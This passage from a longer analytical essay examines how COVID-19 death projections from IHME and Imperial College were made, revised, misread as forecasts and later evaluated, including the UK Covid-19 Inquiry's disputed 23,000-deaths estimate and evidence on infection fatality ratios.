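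Jewell and colleagues also pointed out that many curves fit the early part of an epidemic about equally well. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people die today and daily deaths are growing by about 22% a day. With the bell-shaped curve of daily deaths that IHME used, growth slows steadily until the peak. The curve gives about 4,800 deaths in all if the peak is ten days away, and about 18,500 if it is twenty days away. Both versions match today's figures, and for a week ago they give 15 and 19 deaths. Ordinary reporting delays could easily hide that difference of four deaths, even though the totals differ almost fourfold.

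The death counts were also doubtful. Italy was reporting only deaths in hospital, and in Bergamo unexplained extra deaths were several times the official COVID-19 toll. Missing the same share of deaths throughout makes a place's total too low but doesn't change the shape of its curve. If reporting is slowest at the start, though, early growth looks slower than it was, and IHME projected the rest of the curve from that early growth.

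IHME's published intervals did not account for any of these weaknesses. Jewell and colleagues also objected to the graphs, because the solid central line made the model look more precise than it was. They warned that the upper limit was not a worst case. IHME's projections implied that fewer than 5% of people would catch the virus in the first wave, and if more did, deaths could exceed the upper limit.

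The speed of the revisions was another warning sign. On 27 March IHME projected 10,243 deaths in New York, with a range of 5,167 to 26,444. Three days later it projected 15,546, with a range of 8,016 to 22,255. The central estimate had risen by half while the upper limit had fallen. The national estimate also rose, from 81,114 to more than 93,000 at one point, and in mid-April it dropped by about 8,500 in four days to 60,308.

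### IHME's reply

Murray answered the critics on Fox News on 20 April. He said all models were flawed but IHME's had come closest so far, and he invited others to compare their forecasts with his over the next week or two. He suggested that his critics favoured models that projected a million or more American deaths. He attributed the revisions to irregular state reporting, in which hundreds of deaths from a week earlier could suddenly appear, and to more distancing than expected in the South.

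His colleague Theo Vos defended the shape of the curve. In an article on the website of KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Vos said the team was becoming more confident that places outside the United States were a good guide to it. IHME also had a sound reason for working from deaths. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the team argued that deaths were reported more accurately than cases because places with few tests reserved those tests for the severely ill. Jewell and colleagues agreed that death counts were generally more reliable than case counts.

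Murray's comparison with other models was unfair. Imperial's projections of a million or more American deaths assumed mitigation at most, whereas IHME assumed full distancing, so a lower death toll could not show which group had the better model. A forecast that is accurate for a week or two can still be badly wrong about August. Events over the next ten days confirmed the critics' doubts about the decline after the peak.

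IHME later gave a fuller answer in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Many of the researchers worked at IHME. The study screened 386 models and compared the seven that covered many countries and whose old forecasts were still public. It measured the median error in cumulative deaths as a percentage of the actual number. For forecasts released in October 2020 and checked twelve weeks later, IHME's median error was 24.6%, compared with 23.7% for the best model, from the University of Southern California, and 36.4% for the worst.

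This is good evidence for the model that IHME was using in the autumn, but not for the one behind the figure of 60,000, which IHME had stopped using at the end of April. An early version of the comparison did include that earlier curve model, and tested how well each group predicted the date when deaths would peak. Among models released in April, the curve model had the smallest median error at six weeks' notice, but it was still 23 days, compared with 36 for the weakest model. Every group found the timing hard to predict, which makes the error easier to forgive but was also a reason to publish wider intervals from the start.

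### The interval missing from Imperial's figures

Imperial reported less uncertainty about its death tolls than IHME did. Report 9 gave different totals for different values of R0 and different rules for starting restrictions, but it put no interval around its unmitigated toll of 510,000 deaths. Readers could have worked out a rough one by scaling that total to the report's range for the infection fatality ratio, 0.4% to 1.4%, which gives about 227,000 to 793,000 deaths. The true interval would be wider, because R0 and people's contacts were uncertain too. Even the rough range would have shown MPs how little scientists knew about the virus, and that the unmitigated toll was enormous even at the lower end.

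The same scaling does not work for Ferguson's estimate of 20,000 deaths, because restrictions in the suppression scenarios began when intensive care admissions reached a set level. A deadlier virus would have pushed admissions to that level sooner, and the earlier restrictions would have offset some of the extra deaths. Finding an interval for those scenarios required running the simulation many times with different inputs.

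In early 2021, computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published a study of how uncertain inputs affected the output of CovidSim, the public version of Imperial's code. The program had 940 input parameters. With advice from the Imperial team, they narrowed these to 60 that might matter and then to the 19 that had the most effect. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range, treated every value in it as equally likely, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios included case isolation, household quarantine, general distancing and closures.

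In the first scenario, R0 was 2.4 and restrictions began at 60 new intensive care cases a week. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths, which was near the lower edge of the range that contained the middle 68% of outcomes in the new runs. The average across those runs was almost twice Report 9's figure, and there was a small chance of a toll five or six times as high, roughly 45,000 to 50,000. A minister who saw only Report 9's figure would therefore have had an optimistic idea of what the model projected, even if every statement about the scenario had been correct.

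The second scenario used an R0 of 2.6 and a threshold of 400 cases, the combination for which Report 9 projected the most deaths under this package, 48,000. With the original settings, the simulation took about 600 days to reach 50,000 deaths, but when the scientists varied the inputs, some runs reached that number in less than 200 days.

The scientists also measured how much the program magnified uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation by the average. This ratio was 0.195 for the inputs. For projected deaths it was 0.61 in the first scenario and 0.39 in the second, about three times and twice as large. Most of the spread came from a few inputs, including how far distancing reduced contacts and how soon people with symptoms began to isolate. MPs could usefully have questioned ministers about these inputs, which concerned public behaviour and government organisation.

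Even these wide ranges did not describe the British epidemic well. In both scenarios, simulated deaths rose too slowly at the start, because the real epidemic had begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. The ranges covered only uncertainty about the inputs within a scenario, so they did not account for the scenario itself being wrong. The scientists added that Ferguson and colleagues had never claimed their settings would reproduce the deaths of the following months.

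### Running Imperial's model with later data

A University of Edinburgh group defended the model itself. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) first used CovidSim to reproduce Report 9's main results, then tried to fit it to Britain's recorded deaths. They set restrictions to begin in late March, adjusted the start of the epidemic so that every run had about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, and then varied R0.

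Simulated deaths matched recorded deaths well when R0 was between 3.0 and 3.5, but Report 9 had used values no higher than 2.6. Rice and colleagues concluded that the model could track the epidemic accurately with a higher R0 and an earlier start, and that the lack of those values in early March was not a failure of the model.

Rice and colleagues' evidence is weaker than a successful forecast. They made the model match the number of deaths on 9 April, so only the course of the curve tested it, and they acknowledged that changing other settings might have fitted the data equally well. In the best-fitting runs, about 10% of the population was infected in the first wave. Antibody surveys were finding about 5%, though they may have missed some past infections. Rice and colleagues could not check the projected demand for intensive care, because in March NHS England had stopped publishing the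 number of occupied critical care beds.

Their defence also does little to justify the figure MPs heard. By 25 March, Ferguson's team was already raising its estimate of R0 to about 3, but he still gave the committee a number from the older runs. The MPs had only that projection, and even a good model produces a bad projection when its inputs are out of date.

The reruns also confirmed that any low total would hold only while restrictions lasted. With just 5% to 10% of people immune after the first wave, the model showed a second wave of similar size later in the year if the government lifted the restrictions completely.

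Rice and colleagues also explained an odd result in Report 9's mitigation tables. Closing schools and universities, on top of case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of the over-70s, increased total deaths. In the simulation, the closures held down the first peak, but infections rose again among younger people when schools reopened. The virus was still spreading when the over-70s stopped distancing, and a third, deadlier peak followed. The result applied only to temporary measures that ended without a vaccine. By the time the paper came out in October 2020, cases were rising again, and one expert told the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, of a concern that people would wrongly apply the result to university outbreaks in the new wave.

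### Ferguson's return to the committee

Ferguson went back to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 10 June. Clark reminded him of the 20,000 figure, said that the official toll was now over 40,000 and asked, "What went wrong?"

Ferguson's first answer was that far more people had brought the virus into the country than anyone had realised, so "we had underestimated how far into the epidemic this country was". In the first two weeks of March, probably 1,500 to 2,000 infected people had arrived from Italy and Spain, where large epidemics were under way before the authorities noticed. Imperial had estimated that border screening was missing two thirds of imported cases, but the true share was probably 90%. If screening misses two thirds of cases, the real number is three times the number detected. If it misses 90%, the real number is ten times as high, so Imperial's estimate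 of imported infections was too low by a factor of more than three.

The epidemic was also growing faster than the modellers believed. Ferguson told Andrew Griffith, a Conservative MP, that they had thought cases were doubling about every 4.3 days, but at the fastest point the doubling time was about 3.3 days. Over two weeks, the faster rate produces about twice as many cases. The faster growth and the missed imports explain how the country could be about a week further into the epidemic than the projections assumed.

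His second answer was care homes, which he linked to about half of all the deaths. The team had assumed that the government would shield residents, as its policy required. But infection rates in care homes were probably four times those in the general population. Ferguson thought about half as many people would have died overall if shielding had worked.

Clark was not satisfied, because SAGE had known about the policy in March. Ferguson replied that the policy had not been carried out. He and two other modellers had warned SAGE about care homes in February or early March, but protecting them required extensive testing, which the country could not yet provide. Nobody had foreseen that staff who worked in several homes would carry the virus between them. Matt Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, said that when he asked about care homes, probably in late March, officials did not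 know how many people lived in them.

These explanations are plausible, but they show that the figure depended not only on a lockdown but also on successful shielding and an accurate count of the infections already in the country. The condition Ferguson had attached to the figure in March was only "effectively a lockdown", so MPs who watched the government impose one had reason to think that the condition had been met.

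The assumed fatality ratio, by contrast, was about right. Ferguson told the committee that about 8% of people in England had caught the virus, a figure from Public Health England's antibody surveys, according to *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs*. If the share was similar across the UK and the first wave killed about 50,000 people, as he then expected, just under 1% of infections were fatal, close to the 0.9% Imperial had assumed. The projection of 20,000 deaths was therefore too low mainly because it implied that only about 3% of the population would be infected.

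Clark asked whether the government had taken the right decisions at the right time. Ferguson stood by the measures, but said that introducing them a week earlier would have "reduced the final death toll by at least a half". He reasoned that the epidemic had been doubling every three to four days before the lockdown. On that basis alone, starting a week earlier would have cut infections at the start of the lockdown by 70% to 80%. Ferguson's estimate is more cautious, which makes sense because people had already begun to keep their distance in the week before 23 March.

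Keeling and Nicholas Davies, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, agreed that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives. Keeling doubted that the government could have locked down more than a week sooner. Early advice had suggested that the public would tolerate a lockdown for at most four or five weeks, which he now called a vast underestimate. The estimate of lives saved also depends on what happened afterwards. Mark Woolhouse, who had testified earlier that afternoon, said that nobody could name the best date for a lockdown without knowing how strict it would be, how long it would last and what would follow it.

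Griffith then asked whether central estimates had given people a false sense of certainty when so much was unknown. Davies replied that modellers needed to anchor their results somewhere. His group had also used a central estimate of about 4.3 days for the doubling time, but had based it on eleven studies and carried the disagreement between them through to its results. Ferguson said his team could have tested many more combinations of assumptions with more time. Woolhouse, whose group avoided single predictions, wanted modellers to present a range of outcomes and carefully spell out the scenario behind each one.

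Clark had already asked Ferguson for a new estimate on the same basis as the 20,000. Ferguson put first-wave deaths at around 50,000, depending on how they were counted, and said he could not give a range because he did not have the numbers in front of him.

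## The case that sound conditional projections were misread as predictions

Deaths in both countries far exceeded the projections that assumed restrictions. The philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder argues that the American death toll could not show that IHME's figure of about 60,000 deaths was wrong, because the figure was a conditional projection and the country never met the condition. In his view, the public overlooked the condition in April and expected too few deaths, then later blamed the model for its own misreading.

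### IHME's stated condition

Schroeder was responding to headlines in outlets such as Politico, which called the model "overly optimistic", and Vox, which asked why anyone was still listening to it. He starts by pointing out that the heading on IHME's website was "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and that the research question in its paper also began with the assumption that distancing would continue.

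IHME explained in detail where many of its other inputs came from, but it never argued that every state would adopt strict distancing. It would have needed that argument to forecast deaths, because they depend heavily on what states do, but it could make a conditional projection without thinking the scenario likely.

The political situation also counted against reading the figure as a forecast, because many state and federal officials were plainly reluctant to order strict measures. Schroeder imagines economic projections titled "Assuming Trump Wins Re-election". Once polls showed that Trump would probably lose, treating those projections as a forecast would make little sense, whatever the economists believed.

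If IHME's projection of 60,000 deaths was conditional on strict distancing, it could still have been right even though the United States had 107,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of May. Schroeder calculates that, if the model was accurate, the failure to distance strictly caused about 47,000 of those deaths. He also points out that IHME had assumed the most effective measures available, so 60,000 was close to a best case. People should have taken it as a warning that many more would probably die.

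Schroeder defends the figure as at least reasonable by citing Germany, which acted aggressively and had about 9,000 deaths by the end of its first wave. Germany has about a quarter of the US population, so the equivalent American toll would be 36,000. Britain also locked down, but its government had counted more than 40,000 deaths by 10 June 2020, equivalent to about 200,000 in the United States. Neither country is a reliable test of the figure, because the toll also depended on how far the virus had spread before restrictions began.

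Schroeder is right that the national total alone cannot refute the projection, but the critics had better evidence. IHME's intervals had failed even in New York, where the condition roughly held, and the national count had passed 60,000 before any reopening could have affected it. States that restricted contact late or not at all can explain only part of the error.

### Whether IHME was making a forecast

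IHME's statements are the main evidence against Schroeder's argument, and he reports them fairly. Its director, Christopher Murray, answered critics by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast." Murray pointed to results that had proved accurate and was surprised that most states had not adopted the measures in the model. The website's FAQ also used the word "forecasting" and said the purpose was to help hospitals prepare. Even the research question that began with the assumption referred to the "forecasted" number of deaths.

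Schroeder accepts that the IHME team seems to have thought it was forecasting, but maintains that its model is still best interpreted as a conditional projection because of how the team built and labelled it. A governor deciding on restrictions in April 2020 would have been right to interpret it that way.

This argument is a weaker defence of IHME itself. Schroeder thinks the team probably knew that its assumption was unlikely and used it anyway. Murray's surprise suggests instead that he had expected the states to act. If so, IHME made a forecast based on a mistaken political assumption, and the actual death toll does count against that forecast. Schroeder discloses that he was a visiting fellow at IHME in 2010 and has since written with Murray, but says he had spoken to nobody there since the pandemic began.

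Schroeder says many people share the blame for the confusion, and that IHME could have explained better how people should and should not use its model. Forecasts and conditional projections can look the same on a graph, as a curve of deaths by date, and usually only the documentation shows which is which. Even researchers often miss the difference. Schroeder's example is a website that compared IHME's model with one from Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose developers stated that it "produces forecasts, not projections".

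IHME is probably most to blame. It stated the condition openly, but its director then defended the numbers as forecasts and invited comparison with other groups' forecasts. The White House had less excuse than the public because Birx knew that the model assumed full mitigation. Officials still used it to support a much looser policy.

### The story of Ferguson's U-turn

A similar misunderstanding followed Ferguson's testimony to British MPs. On 25 March 2020 he told them that deaths would probably not exceed about 20,000 under "effectively a lockdown". The next day, The Washington Times reported a "startling turnaround" by a scientist who had earlier predicted up to 500,000 British deaths. Ferguson said both figures came from Report 9, where the higher one was for an unmitigated epidemic and the lower one was for suppression.

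The newspaper did give the condition for the higher figure, explaining in its last paragraph that Imperial had expected more than 500,000 deaths if the country did nothing, and about 250,000 with some mitigation. But it never mentioned the lockdown, so readers had no way of knowing that the lower figure depended on it. The natural explanation was that Imperial had changed its mind.

The newspaper attributed the new figure to data suggesting that the virus spread much faster than scientists had thought, and linked this to the Oxford researchers' tentative idea that half the population might already have caught it. That idea was not Ferguson's. He had told MPs that the epidemic was growing faster than expected, but he thought this strengthened the case for strict distancing.

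Ferguson replied on Twitter on 26 March that his team had not substantially revised its assessment of how many people the virus could kill. The team's estimate of lethality was unchanged, he wrote, and the virus seemed, if anything, slightly more transmissible. The figure he had given Parliament was for an epidemic under the intensive measures then in place. Without them, he still expected up to about 500,000 deaths.

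He was right that the projections had not changed, but the government had changed its policy. On 16 March, someone who thought the government equally likely to choose mitigation, with 250,000 projected deaths, or suppression, with 20,000, would have expected 135,000 deaths on average. After the lockdown began, the same person would have expected close to 20,000, although neither projection had changed. A reporter could have written that far fewer deaths were now expected in Britain because the government had acted. The Washington Times instead presented the lower number as a scientist's reversal.

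Ferguson had made that mistake easier because, in his evidence, he never presented the two figures together and gave the lower one without a time limit or a range.

### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found about ministers

The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2025), concluded in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that ministers, who had expert advisers, also "failed to grasp the distinction between model-based forecasts and scenario modelling". In her terms, forecasts answer "what will" questions and scenarios answer "what if" questions.

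Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, gave the most direct evidence when he said that scenarios "were not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions". Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, described a more basic difficulty. He said he often had to explain a scientific concept many times, and that it was hard work to make sure the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had understood a particular graph. In his private notes, Vallance wrote in June 2020 that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", and in July that he "just couldn't get" doubling times.

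Vallance kept those notes to relieve stress, so they may be harsher than his considered opinion. He also told the Inquiry that he did not think Johnson was necessarily unique in this. Still, doubling times were central to the decisions of March 2020, and someone who does not understand them will struggle to see why a one-week delay could matter so much.

The evidence for Hallett's specific finding is thinner than its wording suggests. In the remark she quotes, Whitty did not say who had interpreted the scenarios as predictions. Her main example also comes from autumn 2020 rather than early in the year. Modellers had drafted several reasonable worst cases, which the government used in public to help justify a second lockdown. When events did not match them, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions. Ferguson told the Inquiry that this was part of a wider portrayal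 of modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

That example shows how the press and some politicians read scenarios. Ministers may have misunderstood them too, or they may have understood them and chosen them because they were alarming. The terminology was also confusing. Hallett defines a reasonable worst case as a "prediction" of the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures, in the same passage that explains why people should not treat scenarios as predictions.

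Advisers and modellers also contributed to the problem. Matt Keeling, a modeller at Warwick, told the Inquiry that politicians often asked questions far beyond the scope of any model, while modellers found it hard to explain the subtleties and uncertainties of their work. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish government's advisory group, said governments often prefer a single best prediction. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, said the government's modelling group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because he was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers could therefore lack the projection they needed because they had not said which policies they would consider.

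Ministers also obscured the choice between policies when they spoke in public. Hallett found that they used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Whitty thought the phrase potentially misleading, because political leaders also had to weigh economic, social and practical concerns. It was especially misleading about conditional projections, because these compared what might happen under different policies and ministers still had to choose one.

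### A worst case that governments knew about

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a conditional projection because it seems unlikely to come true. In her statement on the publication of *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett said that all four UK governments knew in early 2020 that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus and very many people would die. She found that the governments still failed to take the necessary steps, and called February 2020 "a lost month".

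Knowing the figure was not enough, because a reasonable worst case can be unlikely for two reasons. The virus may prove milder or less infectious than planners assume, or somebody will probably act to stop it. A government can fairly discount the scenario for the first reason if the evidence supports it, but not for the second, because the government itself has to act.

In early March, Ferguson had disagreed with SAGE's minutes and thought the virus was as deadly as the scenario assumed. If he was right, the scenario was unlikely mainly because of measures the government had not yet taken and the caution people might show on their own.

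Hallett said that if the government had introduced the restrictions of 16 March sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett also said the lockdown itself should have come a week earlier. In presenting this conclusion, the Inquiry made a mistake much like the one it had criticised ministers for making.

The number behind it came from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Most of the team, including Ferguson, worked at Imperial. They built a model of transmission in care homes, hospitals and the wider community, and fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds and test results in seven English regions. They then reran the model with the lockdown date changed.

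| Timing of the first lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | not given |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The first two central estimates differ by 23,000 deaths, or about 47%; the Inquiry used 48%. Subtracting the limits of the interval from 48,600 gives a reduction of between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths by this much. They also warned that it could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune, unless the government also brought forward its autumn measures. The figure therefore covers only the first wave.

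The Inquiry's main report, published in November 2025, kept most of this caution, using the words "estimated" and "could have". In the Executive Summary, however, the Inquiry wrote that "modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%". Hallett's statement was in between. She said the evidence "suggests" the number "would have been reduced". The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* used "Modelling shows". BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths" in England, without mentioning the model or the interval.

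On 19 February 2026 the director general of the UK's statistics regulator, Humpherson, wrote to the Inquiry about the Executive Summary. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026), he objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the figure was. An interval reflects only the uncertainty that modellers can quantify, and the assumptions they have to make add more. Humpherson stressed that he was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions about when the government should have acted.

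He also found that the Inquiry had described the wrong scenario. According to the Executive Summary, 23,000 was the effect of moving the compulsory lockdown from 23 to 16 March. The Office for Statistics Regulation checked with Ferguson, who confirmed that the model had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In that scenario, people would have started distancing around 9 March and entered lockdown around 16 March.

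Suppose that infections double every three and a half days without measures, and every seven days under voluntary measures. Without measures, infections would quadruple in the week before a lockdown on 16 March. If voluntary measures began on 9 March, infections would only double that week, so the lockdown would start with half as many. The earlier voluntary measures therefore account for some of the 23,000 deaths, and moving the lockdown alone would have prevented fewer, though the published estimate cannot show how many fewer.

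Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied the same day (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). He accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and that the summary had not sufficiently expressed the uncertainty. He said the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries and would publish his letter on its website. He defended the finding about timing, saying Hallett had relied on all the evidence and not on one model.

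Connah's answer about the scenario was less satisfactory. He wrote that Knock and colleagues had not made clear that their estimate included earlier voluntary measures, and that Ferguson's confirmation did "not change the position". Humpherson had agreed that the paper was unclear. The lack of clarity explains the Inquiry's mistake, but it does not make 23,000 the right number for moving the lockdown alone.

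Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who write a newsletter about medical evidence, had criticised the Inquiry from the start. On the day the Module 2 report came out, they complained in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that it often took premises at face value. Heneghan was also involved in the events, since Johnson had invited him to a meeting with dissenting scientists in September 2020.

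Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that they returned to the subject after the regulator's letter. They argued that the estimate rested on uncertain assumptions about the spread of the virus and the public's response, and that it mixed legal restrictions with voluntary changes in behaviour. They also accused the Inquiry of contradicting itself by presenting a scenario as a fact after faulting ministers for confusing forecasts with scenarios.

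The critics' charge of inconsistency is fair, and Ferguson's confirmation supports their point about mixed effects. But *Science Translational Medicine* had published the modelling in July 2021, so they were wrong to say that it was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal. Two statisticians had also already tested some of the assumptions, so the complaint that nobody can test them goes too far.

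### Whether a conditional projection can ever be wrong

One objection to Schroeder's defence of IHME is that if a modeller can explain away every bad result by saying that the condition was not met, a conditional projection seems impossible to prove wrong. The 23,000 estimate is hard to test because it concerns a past that never happened, so no future death count can contradict it.

Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model used by Knock and colleagues, examined how it represented changes in transmission, and found specific faults in the analysis. The model used a series of straight lines that could bend at only twelve dates, most of them dates of government announcements or measures. The March dates were the 16th, 23rd and 25th, with none for the advice to self-isolate on 13 March or the closure of schools on 20 March.

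Wood and Wit replaced the straight lines with a flexible curve shaped by the data, and corrected the assumed times from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to hospital. In their version, R had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown, whereas Knock and colleagues had found it well above 1 in every region just before the lockdown began. Wood and Wit concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the original analysis to estimate deaths under different lockdown dates, but did not conclude that lockdowns had no effect. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) later extended the analysis to several other European countries.

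The published interval of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths reflects uncertainty within one version of the model, so it does not cover this disagreement. If Wood and Wit are right, earlier measures and voluntary caution did more to slow the epidemic than the original analysis suggested. Imposing the compulsory lockdown sooner would then have saved fewer lives, but introducing the voluntary measures sooner might have saved many. Their result is therefore a stronger objection to the Inquiry's description of the estimate than to Hallett's view that the government should have acted sooner.

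Researchers can also check a projection's inputs. Nobody observed the unmitigated epidemic that Imperial modelled, but Knock and colleagues later estimated that the infection fatality ratio in England was 1.00% at the start of the first wave (interval 0.85% to 1.21%), close to Imperial's assumption of 0.9%. They put R0 at 2.8, so Imperial's assumption of 2.4 was too low. Another test is to rerun the model with the conditions that actually occurred, as researchers have done with Imperial's code.

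Britain's official death count neither refuted nor confirmed the projection of 510,000 deaths, because the projection's condition was not met.

The objection is strongest when a projection's condition is vague. The White House's "full mitigation" was undefined, so nobody can determine whether the country achieved it. Ferguson's "effectively a lockdown" was also too vague to test, because it left out the shielding of care homes that his figure assumed. By contrast, anyone could check which states had met IHME's condition.

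## How many people would have died without restrictions

Imperial projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in an unmitigated epidemic. Recorded deaths cannot directly test these projections, but researchers have since measured how deadly the virus was and studied how people behaved before legal orders and without them.

The fairest way to judge what governments achieved is to compare actual deaths with the deaths that would have occurred if people had taken precautions voluntarily, without legal restrictions. That toll is lower than Imperial's projection for an unmitigated epidemic and much harder to estimate.

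### How deadly the virus was

Imperial assumed an average infection fatality ratio (IFR) of 0.9% for Great Britain. The largest direct check is *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic* (Ward, Atchison and colleagues, 2021). The researchers posted home antibody tests to randomly selected adults, and 105,651 people completed one between 20 June and 13 July 2020. After correcting for errors in the test, they estimated that 6.0% had antibodies, or about 3.4 million infections. Dividing 30,180 deaths by that number gives an IFR of 0.90%.

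That calculation leaves out deaths in care homes, which Imperial's ratio was meant to cover. When Ward and colleagues included them and used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year), the ratio rose to 1.58%. Both figures may be somewhat high, because some infected people never develop detectable antibodies and others lose them within months.

*Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) combined 2,073 antibody surveys from 53 countries with estimates of total COVID-19 deaths. For mid-April 2020, it estimated an infection-fatality ratio of 1.57% in the UK (interval 1.22% to 2.47%) and 1.28% in the United States (0.77% to 1.88%). *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months* estimated a lower ratio for England, 0.67% during 2020, but it relied on swab surveys that began in May,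 after the worst weeks of the first wave.

Some critics argued for much lower infection fatality ratios (IFRs). Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, found a median of 0.27% across 51 locations. A commentator in UnHerd (2021) calculated that, with later, lower estimates, Imperial's model would have projected 165,000 to 250,000 UK deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic. Those totals imply an IFR of about 0.3% to 0.44%. If that range were right, the 30,180 deaths in the English survey would imply 7 to 10 million infections, two to three times as many as the survey found.

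A worldwide median infection fatality rate (IFR) is a poor guide to Britain because the virus was far deadlier for older people, and Britain's population is older than the world's. In April 2020 the estimated IFR was 1.57% in the UK and 0.44% in Brazil. Adjusted to the world's age structure, the figures are 0.81% and 0.43%, so age explains about two thirds of the gap. A projection for Britain should use the unadjusted figure because it reflects the country's actual age structure.

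Levin, Hanage and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19*, summarised the pattern in rich countries with a simple formula, in which the IFR is a percentage:

log10(IFR) = −3.27 + 0.0524 × age

Each extra ten years of age multiplies the risk by about 3.3. The table compares this formula and the 2022 estimates with the ratios in the version of Report 9 that SAGE received. The later estimates are for the age in brackets, so the comparison is approximate.

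| Age group | Ferguson and colleagues | Levin and colleagues | 2022 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 (45) | 0.17% | 0.12% | 0.29% |
| 50 to 59 (55) | 0.75% | 0.41% | 0.62% |
| 60 to 69 (65) | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 70 to 79 (75) | 6.1% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 80 and over (85) | 9.5% | 15% | 13% |

Imperial seems to have overestimated the risk for people in their fifties, sixties and seventies and underestimated it for the oldest people. These errors partly cancel out in the total.

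The average also depends on who catches the virus. In the English survey, about 3% of people over 65 had antibodies, compared with 7% of those aged 15 to 44. If every age group had been infected at the same rate, the survey's age-specific ratios would average about 1.4%. An uncontrolled epidemic would not have spread that evenly, because older people have fewer contacts, but it would have infected many more of them than the first wave did.

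Imperial's infection fatality ratio of 0.9% was about right or somewhat low for Britain in early 2020, so the evidence does not support the complaint that Imperial exaggerated how deadly the virus was. The ratio mattered less for choosing between policies than for projecting the death toll. When Ferguson and colleagues tried ratios from 0.25% to 1.0%, the relative effectiveness of the different measures hardly changed.

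### How far it would have spread

Imperial projected that 81% of people would catch the virus in an unmitigated epidemic. No large country came near that share in the first wave. About 13% of adults in London had antibodies by July 2020. According to Levin and colleagues, about 1.6 million of New York City's 8 million residents, or 20%, had caught the virus by late April. The highest share in the studies Ioannidis collected up to September 2020 was 53.4%.

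People in London and New York had cut their contacts sharply, so those shares are far below what an uncontrolled epidemic would have reached. The 53.4% figure shows that the virus could infect more than half of a community within months, but it came from a single location and does not show that the same share of a whole country would have been infected.

Theory gives a better idea of the minimum number of deaths. An epidemic begins to shrink once enough people are immune to bring R down to 1. If everyone mixes equally, that share is 1 − 1/R0, or 58% at an R0 of 2.4. An uncontrolled epidemic infects well over 58% because so many people are still infectious when it reaches that threshold. Temporary distancing at the right time could prevent the excess infections, but without a vaccine the virus would keep returning until about 58% were immune. Scaling Imperial's death total from 81% infected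 to 58% gives roughly 370,000 deaths. Uneven mixing would lower the threshold somewhat, and a higher R0 would raise it.

Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial projected 410,000 deaths without mitigation at an R0 of 2.0 and 550,000 at 2.6. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020), from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, used a separate model in which contacts varied by age. A University of Washington summary of the same title gives its unmitigated projection as 23 million cases and 350,000 deaths. That death toll is about a third lower than Imperial's central figure, a reasonable indication of how much the projections depended on the choice of model.

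All of Imperial's totals left out deaths from a lack of hospital beds, but Report 9's assumptions give a rough upper limit on deaths from a lack of critical care. If none of the roughly 700,000 patients who needed critical care had received it, the half expected to survive with it would also have died, adding about 350,000 deaths and raising the toll to about 860,000.

### What people would have done without orders

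Voluntary caution could have made a much larger difference than any of these adjustments. The next table applies the final-size equation to 66 million people at an IFR of 0.9%, assuming that people cut transmission by a fixed amount until the epidemic ends. The second column uses Imperial's R0 and the third uses the value of about 3 that Ferguson had adopted by 25 March.

| Voluntary cut in transmission | Deaths at R0 = 2.4 | Deaths at R0 = 3 |
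|---|---|---|
| None | 520,000 | 560,000 |
| 20% | 460,000 | 520,000 |
| One third | 380,000 | 470,000 |
| One half | 185,000 | 345,000 |
| 60% | No large epidemic | 185,000 |

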